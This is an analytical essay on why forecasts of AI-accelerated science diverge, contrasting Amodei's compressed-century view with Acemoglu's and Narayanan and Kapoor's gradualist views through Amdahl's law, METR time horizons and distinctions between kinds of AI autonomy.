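# Fast and slow forecasts of AI-accelerated science: how much of the disagreement is about autonomy?

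## What the forecasts claim, and what autonomy means in them

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, write and run code, search the literature, propose hypotheses and, in a few laboratories, choose and carry out experiments. Forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up science. Some expect compressed progress, meaning many decades of advance within about five to ten years. Others expect gradual gains over decades, as people and institutions learn to use the technology.

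On the fast side, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.53% to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. The innovation economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote the same bound as 0.55% in *AI in Science*.

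### Why the two figures do not meet

Acemoglu multiplies three estimates drawn from earlier studies: AI could affect about 20% of the work Americans do, firms could profitably use it on 23% of that work, and it would cut costs there by 14.4% on average. The result is a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. He then lowers this to 0.53% because the early evidence comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. He assumes that at most 73% of the affected work is of this easier kind and that gains on the rest are a quarter as large, though he calls these assumptions speculative. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts US productivity growth since 1947 at about 2% a year, and Acemoglu's bound would add roughly 0.05 percentage points a year.

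Acemoglu's multiplication leaves out AI doing science. He sets it aside at the start on the assumption, stated in half a sentence, that large advances of this sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". His estimate therefore covers the whole economy but omits the one channel on which Amodei's forecast depends.

Amodei's 5 to 10 years start on the day powerful AI exists, which is his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set aside the question of when. His forecast is therefore conditional on powerful AI arriving. If it arrived in 2036, he and Acemoglu could both be right.

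Agrawal and colleagues say economists are split because they consider AI's effects on different kinds of production. Acemoglu treats AI as replacing labour in the production of goods and services, while the growth economist Chad Jones has considered what happens if it speeds up the production of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues also note that people who run AI companies share the second outlook and use it to raise money. That financial interest is a fair reason to discount Amodei's confidence, but not his reasoning.

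### Four meanings of autonomy

Both forecasts depend on how much AI can do without people, but they measure it differently. Acemoglu uses a share of tasks. Amodei's definition includes how long AI works alone and whether it can operate laboratory equipment. Forecasters use "autonomy" for all three, and also for permission to act, so it helps to distinguish these four meanings.

**Task length.** An agent that can produce a sound statistical analysis of a set of brain recordings, a task that would take a trained researcher a day, has a day of autonomy in this sense. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made this the standard measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, timed on skilled humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-day horizon may finish such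 a task in minutes. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and concludes that the models are still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

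The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human timings were treated, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The benchmark may also overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. Anyone who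 forecasts from "AI can do week-long tasks" therefore has to specify how that week is measured.

One measure of autonomy is the share of a laboratory's work that gets done with no person stepping in. OpenAI estimates something close to this for its own agents in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These percentages cover only the work that staff handed to agents, not all of OpenAI's research, so they leave out, for example, a morning a scientist spends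 deciding that a line of work is hopeless.

**Authority to act.** A system may be able to do something and still need someone's approval. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a research system that runs the same software in three modes with different permissions. In the first, scientists accept or revise both its proposed objectives and its analysis of results in each round. In the second, they review only the analysis, and in the third they review nothing. OpenAI's agents work at the supervised end. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

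One reason to keep people involved is that AI systems' judgment lags behind their execution. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, also distinguishes automating research tasks from automating scientific judgment. But better judgment would not guarantee autonomy, since a regulator or a cautious employer can withhold authority from a very capable system.

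*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist that King helped to build in the 2000s. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probabilities of its hypotheses. The AI Scientist, a more recent system, goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, working entirely on a computer. Adam had greater physical reach, but in a very narrow domain.

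Some researchers combine these meanings into a single scale. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for chemistry, ranks agents by the outermost loop they can reliably close with no person involved: first computation, then physical experiment, then the choice of research agenda. That order suits chemistry, where an agenda is of little use without experiments, but in mathematics an agent could set its own agenda and never need a laboratory. King also uses a scale, with six levels, but insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and the importance of the results. On his scale, a system that works within a question fixed by humans may produce more important results than one with complete freedom.

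### Arrival and consequence

People can disagree about whether autonomous AI researchers will arrive soon, and about how much they would speed up science once they arrive. A headline forecast combines both questions, but different evidence bears on each.

Ines and Tom are two invented forecasters who each estimate how many years' worth of ordinary progress a field will make in the next ten calendar years. For simplicity, autonomous researchers in this example either arrive immediately or don't arrive in those ten years. If p is the chance of arrival and s is the speed-up given arrival, the expected progress is 10 × [(1 − p) + p × s] years. Ines gives arrival an 80% chance and expects a sixfold speed-up, so she forecasts 50 years of progress. Tom gives arrival a 40% chance and expects a 1.5-fold speed-up, so he forecasts 12 years.

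We can find what drives the gap by changing one number at a time. If Tom adopts Ines's probability, his forecast rises from 12 years to 14. If he keeps his own probability and adopts her speed-up, it rises to 30. They disagree mostly about the size of the speed-up, so discussing AI timelines would hardly narrow the gap.

Now add Mara, who agrees with Ines about the speed-up but thinks arrival very unlikely.

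| Forecaster | Chance of arrival | Speed-up if they arrive | Expected progress in ten years | Forecast on news of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | 6 times | 50 years | 60 years |
| Tom | 40% | 1.5 times | 12 years | 15 years |
| Mara | 5% | 6 times | 12.5 years | 60 years |

Tom and Mara would give similar answers in a survey that asked only for the total. But if autonomous researchers arrived, Mara's forecast would immediately match Ines's, while Tom's would barely change.

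The exercise works only if everyone means the same thing by "arrival". If Ines is thinking of an agent that finishes week-long computing tasks and Tom of a system that can run a laboratory, they will report different probabilities even if they agree on all the facts. A looser threshold makes arrival more likely and should also make the speed-up smaller, but people often adjust only the probability.

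Real forecasts seldom divide neatly into arrival and consequence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come close to a pure forecast of arrival in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The milestone concerns AI research, so a forecast for cancer biology needs a further step. Amodei's figure is almost purely a forecast of consequence. Acemoglu's remark about science could express doubt about either. Agrawal and colleagues doubt both. They expect human judgment to stay hard for AI over about ten years, and slow stages such as experiments and clinical trials to hold back overall progress.

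### What would count as faster science

That example gave an exact figure for the speed-up, but nobody can measure it directly. Papers are the easiest thing to count, but perhaps the worst guide to the speed-up now that software can write them. King warns that automating paper production is not the same as producing scientific insight, and he finds the results of paper-writing systems largely incremental.

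Counting discoveries is better, but someone has to decide what qualifies. Amodei counts only major ones, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks biology makes about one a year and that together they drive more than half of its progress. A less selective count can give absurd answers. Working out a protein's structure once took a doctoral thesis, and the AI system AlphaFold predicts one in seconds. If we counted protein structures, biology would already have sped up more than Amodei's essay forecasts. But the engineer Karthik Duraisamy points out in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that AlphaFold solved one problem, predicting a protein's static shape from its amino-acid sequence, and biology has many others.

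Approved drugs are a firmer measure, but human trials often take years, so a burst of discovery could be well under way before approvals increased. Productivity statistics lag even further and can miss benefits. A treatment that gives retired people ten healthy years is an enormous gain to them but barely raises output per hour worked. Economic statistics can also overstate benefits. Acemoglu illustrates how AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%, if part of the new activity were harmful, such as manipulative advertising.

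Progress is hard to measure even from inside a single organisation. OpenAI can count the code its researchers change and the experiments they run, but it expects overall progress to lag behind both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence that few outsiders see, yet METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is running at about twice the historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That is a wide range for one company in a field where results come back quickly.

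### Amdahl's law

Whatever the measure, a project can go only as fast as its slow parts allow. Economists and engineers call such a part a bottleneck: a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Duraisamy borrows a formula for this from computer architecture, Amdahl's law. Let a project take one unit of time, and let AI speed up a fraction f of it by a factor S. The accelerated part now takes f/S and the rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole goes faster by

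1 / (1 − f + f/S).

As S grows without limit, f/S shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f).

If a ten-month study consists of four months of reading, planning and analysis and six months of growing cells, f is 0.4. An AI that made the four months instantaneous would cut the study to six months, a speed-up of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. An AI that did its part 90 times faster would already achieve 1.65, so further improvement in the AI would add almost nothing. If nine of the ten months were thinking and computing, f would be 0.9, and the same instantaneous AI would cut the study to one month, so the ceiling would be 10. Duraisamy, an engineer, estimates that mathematics is close to this second case. He also estimates that AI can address perhaps 30% of the work in commercial aviation, which involves prototypes, test flights and regulators, and this caps the gain at about 1.4. He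 presents both estimates as guesses.

Amodei's tenfold rate is exactly the ceiling for f = 0.9, so if the steps of biological research stayed the same, AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the elapsed time. OpenAI's 46% cannot be used as f because it is a share of tasks rather than of elapsed time, and a laboratory could automate most of its tasks and still wait just as long for cells to divide.

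The law does assume that the steps stay the same. Duraisamy allows that the proportions may change once AI passes some threshold, and Amodei expects it to find experimental methods that replace slow ones, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. In the ten-month study, that would mean shortening the six months of cell growth. Instantaneous thinking alone would make the study 1.7 times as fast, and also cutting cell growth to three months would double that to 3.3.

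## The case for a century of progress in a decade

Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish. Amodei's tenfold figure describes how many important discoveries a field makes in a year, and a field can raise that number by running more projects at once, even if no single project gets faster. Most of his case is about where biology's discoveries come from, because whether biology could do this depends on it.

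### What powerful AI already includes

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than Nobel Prize winners and able to use everything a person working remotely has, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It has no body, but it can order materials, give people instructions, and operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and its copies can work on separate problems or collaborate. It can work on its own for days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking questions when it needs to.

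So he assumes autonomy rather than forecasting it. The definition includes long tasks, a very wide range of tasks, and some ability to act in the physical world. He also implicitly assumes authority to act, since an AI that orders materials and directs experiments must have someone's permission.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), repeats the definition of powerful AI word for word and does predict its arrival. He sees a decent chance of it within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few. His reasons are that models have improved steadily for about a decade as developers added computing power and training, and that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code. These reasons support an early arrival but don't bear on how fast biology would move afterwards, which the 2024 essay addresses.

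### Where major discoveries come from

Amodei attributes over half of biology's progress to roughly one major discovery a year. These discoveries are usually techniques, and his list includes CRISPR, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, engineered immune cells that attack cancer, and a method for making neurons fire by shining light on them. He thinks such tools matter because they help researchers overcome biology's complexity and its shortage of clear data.

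Even if major discoveries account for "over half" of progress, making them ten times as often doesn't by itself give him a tenfold speed-up. If they account for half and everything else continues as before, the total rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times the old one, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress. To reach a century, he also needs to claim that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. It may well follow eventually, but only with further work. He notes himself that CRISPR needed a string of improvements, such as fewer edits to the wrong gene, before doctors could use it safely.

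Amodei argues that more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries because very few researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill. This pattern is certainly evidence against pure luck. If 30 major discoveries had fallen at random among 10,000 equally able laboratories, there would be only about a 4% chance that any laboratory had more than one. But the pattern is much weaker evidence against the effects of money and reputation. A scientist with one famous result gets bigger grants, better students and more attention, which make a second discovery more likely even if she is no more talented than her rivals. Separating the two explanations would require comparing researchers with similar funding, or looking at what repeat discoverers were like before their first success. Amodei does neither, and relies on examples and his own experience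 as a biologist.

He also argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. A cleverer reader of the literature might have saved several of those years, but much of the wait was for data. The Japanese team that noticed the repeated sequences in 1987 did not know what they were for. Biologists worked out that the repeats belonged to a bacterial immune system only in the mid-2000s, once they had sequenced enough viruses to find matches. Gene editing followed about seven years later.

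The problem was different with mRNA vaccines, another of his examples, because there was already a talented researcher but other scientists would not back the work. A million more people with good ideas would not have helped unless some of them also decided who got the grants.

Amodei's best evidence against the money explanation is that successful projects often began as scrappy afterthoughts rather than large, well-funded efforts. This counts only the scrappy projects that worked, so it can't show how often such projects succeed. And AlphaFold, which he offers as proof of principle, depended on very expensive earlier work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaFold, says in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) that the system learned from about 150,000 protein structures, which was just about enough. Biologists had spent thirty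 to forty years working out those structures with costly equipment.

More researchers also help only if they can work in parallel. Some discoveries have serial dependence, meaning one must be finished before the next can begin, but Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, are independent and that hundreds remain to be made. A tenfold rate sustained for a decade would use about a hundred, so by his estimate there are more than enough. The medical benefits look less independent than the tools. He expects better measurement to lead to a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but someone must first build the instrument and then use it to find the cause.

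He describes a compressed century mostly by extending past trends. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he suggests that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by about 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, and he extrapolates from this to about 150 years, though he admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths. He expects to be wrong on the details, so these figures are best read as a rough guide to scale.

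### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei takes a position between two that he rejects. One is that superior intelligence will remake the world within days. The other, a worry he credits to the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias, is that data and social obstacles limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence adds very little. He borrows a question from economics, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, which can be low for the same reason that an air force short of planes gains little from another pilot. He lists five things that limit it.

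Cells and animals take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends accurate prediction by only ten days.

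Amodei thinks the constraints people impose through laws, habits and governments have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though he expects clinical trials to go faster for drugs that work very well.

Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Slow experiments and serial dependence explain why he settles on ten. Suppose a treatment needs four successive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting 18 months. That takes six years however clever the experimenter, but a thousand such programmes could run at once. This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He says in a footnote that AI might reduce the number of rounds by learning more from each. But a thousand programmes would need a thousand times as many animals, machines and technicians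 as one, and he does not estimate how many programmes biology could support.

He regards most of these limits as temporary. He thinks intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around them, for example by experimenting on cells instead of animals, inventing new measuring instruments, or working in jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, but he gives no model of it, and the timing matters a great deal over 5 to 10 years. Researchers can trust a test on cells in place of a test on animals only after comparing the two on enough treatments, and that comparison takes as long as the animal tests do. If such alternatives took eight years to become available, most of the decade would be gone.

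### Virtual biologist or directed tool

Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field because they think it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them with laboratory robots or by instructing people, and invents new methods. He compares it to a principal investigator, the senior scientist who directs graduate students. He insists on this because of his own list of limits. If biology is limited by data and experiments, software that only studies existing data won't remove that limit.

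Amodei's definition leaves room for people to direct the AI, since a smart employee usually has a boss. If a scientist set a question and returned a month later for the answer, leaving the system to plan the work, order materials and interpret results, she could oversee dozens of such projects, and nearly all of Amodei's argument would still apply. If she had to approve every step, biology could run only as many projects as its scientists could closely supervise. And if her decisions took up a tenth of each project's elapsed time, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at tenfold, even if cells grew instantly.

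A closely directed tool could still be very useful, for example by searching the literature for overlooked connections or making AlphaFold-sized advances on single problems. But it would give existing scientists better help, whereas the forecast depends on the equivalent of many more talented scientists. The forecast therefore needs AI that can do long and varied work with little supervision, though not AI that sets its own research agenda.

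### Other routes to a fast forecast

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought reach a similar figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) without an account of how discoveries happen. They add up the thinking that people and AI contribute to research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's contribution grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year and the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. They describe this as 600 times faster, dividing a 2,400% increase by a 4% one. Measured in doublings, it is about 80 times faster.

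Then they ask what would happen once AI's total research effort matched humanity's. They use an idea production function, an equation linking research inputs to the rate of new discoveries:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work when many work at once, and −2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If S grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25%, a year. To make that ten times faster, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10, and then grow by 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Over a decade that multiplies effort by 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 600. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort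 grows by a factor of about ten million in the decade after it matches humanity's.

This version treats research as pure thinking. When they add physical labour and equipment, with 30% of the weight and no growth, the same method requires about 7,000 times as much thinking. They allow for 10,000, still far below ten million. The result depends heavily on the equation, which multiplies thinking and physical inputs together, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In a footnote they try a harsher version, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then yields only about 13 times the usual growth rate, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case no longer seems clear.

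They also differ from Amodei in averaging progress over all technology, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a hundred years of progress even if medicine made none. They consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, but expect less explosive progress in drug development.

Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, goes further in one sentence of *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that progress would obviously be quite different if "a decade's worth of research" took a year, or a month. A month would mean a 120-fold speed-up. The sentence is conditional and follows a remark about using AI to do AI research, so it isn't a forecast for science in general. His wider optimism assumes abundant intelligence and energy, good governance, and robots that build more robots and chip factories. He imagines people solving high-energy physics in one year and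 beginning to colonise space the next. Amodei uses high-energy physics as his example of a field where intelligence cannot make up for missing data.

Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he sees a very good chance of AGI within five years, but says it still requires advances in continuous learning, long-term planning and memory. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient.

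That figure depends on simulating a cell accurately enough that researchers need the laboratory only to check results. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says he has dreamed of this for over twenty years. AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules interact in pairs, but a living cell involves long cascades of these interactions. He expects to model a single pathway next, then perhaps a yeast cell.

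| Forecaster | Speed | What must come first | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Powerful AI | Major discoveries come mainly from talent, and many can proceed in parallel |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technology in under 10 years, averaged over all fields | AI research effort equal to humanity's | Extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments |
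| Altman | Perhaps a decade of research in a year or a month | Abundant intelligence and energy | AI speeds up AI research, and robots build robots |
| Hassabis | Ten times the Industrial Revolution in a decade | AGI, after several more advances | Neural networks can learn to simulate nature |

AI researchers as a group are less sure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong, similar to the results of earlier surveys going back to 2016. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80% within thirty years. Because that question assumes such machines already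 exist, the respondents' doubt is about how quickly explosive progress would follow.

### Does more intelligence keep helping?

The AI researcher François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI can do, thinks that intelligence may have diminishing returns. The blogger Noah Smith quotes him at length in Noahpinion. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into understanding, and he thinks that efficiency has an upper limit. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. He grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can mostly get these from tools. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responded to an earlier essay of his.

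Chollet's objection, if correct, weakens Amodei's argument less than one might expect. Amodei's central claim is that discoveries would come ten times faster if there were many more talented, creative researchers, and a million copies of a scientist no better than today's best would meet that condition. Smith makes the same point about AI in general, noting that nobody knows how to raise the birth rate much but companies can build more data centres. This reply doesn't settle how much the millionth copy would add. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponent of 0.75 allows for some duplicated work, and their footnote with a harsher assumption shows how much depends on that allowance.

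Smith also suggests benefits of AI that don't depend on exceptional intelligence. The German company Zeiss makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines, but nobody at Zeiss can write down exactly how, because the knowledge is spread across many employees' small habits. AI that watched a production line through sensors might learn these habits and suggest improvements. It might also find regularities in nature that are too complicated for a person to hold in mind or explain. Linguists failed for decades to reduce language to simple rules, yet language models learned to use it. Smith offers these as possibilities, but if AI can find regularities that people can't grasp, that counts against Chollet's view that groups of people with good tools can match what machines do.

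Others defend the stronger claim that greater intelligence would itself speed up progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Citations are the obvious measure, but they also follow reputation, so this evidence has the same flaw as the evidence from repeat discoverers. They also mention a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of players who voted on each move with advice from strong professionals. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, argue that few real tasks resemble it in this way. In many others, they argue, chance limits how far anyone can reduce error, and trained people are already close to that limit.

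Sceptics also argue from computational complexity, since many problems become vastly harder as they grow. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this ignores the extra resources an AI could use and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Protein folding shows how a problem can be hard in general but manageable in practice. According to Hassabis, an average protein could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, too many to check in the lifetime of the universe. AlphaFold learned which shapes were plausible and searched only those.

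The investor Clifford Sosin, in a passage Smith quotes, makes an objection that is harder to answer. He argues that people know only scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. A better reasoner fills the gaps faster where they are smooth, as in mathematics and programming, but does not produce new facts. AlphaFold fits this description, since its training began with 150,000 measured structures. Amodei's answer has to be the virtual biologist, which would gather new facts by experiment. If Sosin is right, the forecast depends on how far AI can act in the physical world and on how many experiments the world's laboratories can run for it.

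The reviewer in Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* finds the argument plausible for measurement techniques, where small teams often make the breakthroughs, and much less so for institutions. People have proposed clever reforms of American healthcare and defence procurement for decades, but those reforms have lacked political will, and the reviewer doubts that more intelligence would supply it.

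## The case for gradual change: AI as a normal technology

The Arena reviewer's doubt concerned healthcare and defence procurement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a similar doubt about AI's effects in general. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because people and organisations will take that long to work out how to use it.

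*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the view seems to allow for something very like AGI within a few decades, which would hardly be normal. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the rhetoric of calling AI normal at all. The label has caused a good deal of confusion, but the paper fairly clearly forecasts very large effects that arrive slowly.

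Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind much. This makes their view hard to refute with news about models, but their reasons for expecting each step to take time are easier to check.

### From a method to its effects

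The essay distinguishes AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications that companies build with them, and both from adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use an application. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, including the changes in work, training and law that it requires. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, split adoption in two and illustrate the stages with software.

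| Stage | Example | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A language model | Computing power and new research ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Testing in real conditions, and knowledge nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning and habit |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | The structure of organisations, law and collective decisions |

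Applications take longest to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before then. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

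Adoption can lag even where little can go wrong. The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a gain of about 25% on the work done with AI, so the total was small mainly because people used it so little. The guide adds that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

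Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often needs many people to agree. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious.

### What benchmarks leave out

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and hardly tests the practical skills lawyers need. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a right answer, but automating it would change the profession very little. Preparing court filings matters much more but is harder to test, because good lawyers disagree about strategy. The essay concludes that tasks that are easier to measure are less like the work that defines a profession.

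In his July keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds the problem of reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark may succeed every time on seven tasks out of ten, in which case a firm can safely give it those seven. But it may instead fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, and then a firm can't leave it unsupervised on any of them. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, and neither does METR's 50% time horizon. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, measuring how consistent they were, how well they handled small changes, whether they detected their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

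This criticism applies less to some of the newer evidence. OpenAI's 46% comes from tasks that its staff wanted done rather than from an exam. In May 2026, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined a Google demonstration in which a few dozen agents built an operating system for $916.92. They complained that the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had neither defined human intervention nor checked whether the agents had copied existing code. But they accepted it as further evidence that agents can work almost autonomously on certain tasks for very long periods, which puts them not far from the fast forecasters on task length.

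They disagree about whether completed tasks add up to a finished job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates that coding is roughly a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that third would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast, and he thinks the other two parts are growing. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) gives a similar estimate from personal experience of mathematics, a productivity gain of about 50%, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours.

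### Autonomy that AI has to learn through use

The arguments so far take AI's abilities as given and concern how soon people will benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI can acquire some abilities only through use. On their account, no company could build strong AGI entirely in the laboratory and then release it finished. Their joint essay with the *AI 2027* team defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans.

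*AI as Normal Technology* compares the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate chess exactly and losing does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra identifies two delays in Narayanan's argument: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects.

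Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same loop to run separately in each industry, and for harder tasks in each organisation, because much of what workers know is unwritten and privacy rules restrict what companies can share. They also think that where new scientific knowledge requires experiments on people, as in testing drugs or economic policies, societies won't, and shouldn't, allow those experiments to multiply quickly just to develop AI.

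If they are right, autonomy results partly from diffusion. A car, for example, becomes able to drive itself through practice on the road, which requires a licence and willing passengers. How readily institutions adopt AI would then affect both the chance of getting autonomous AI researchers and how much those researchers would speed up science, so a forecaster can't estimate the two separately.

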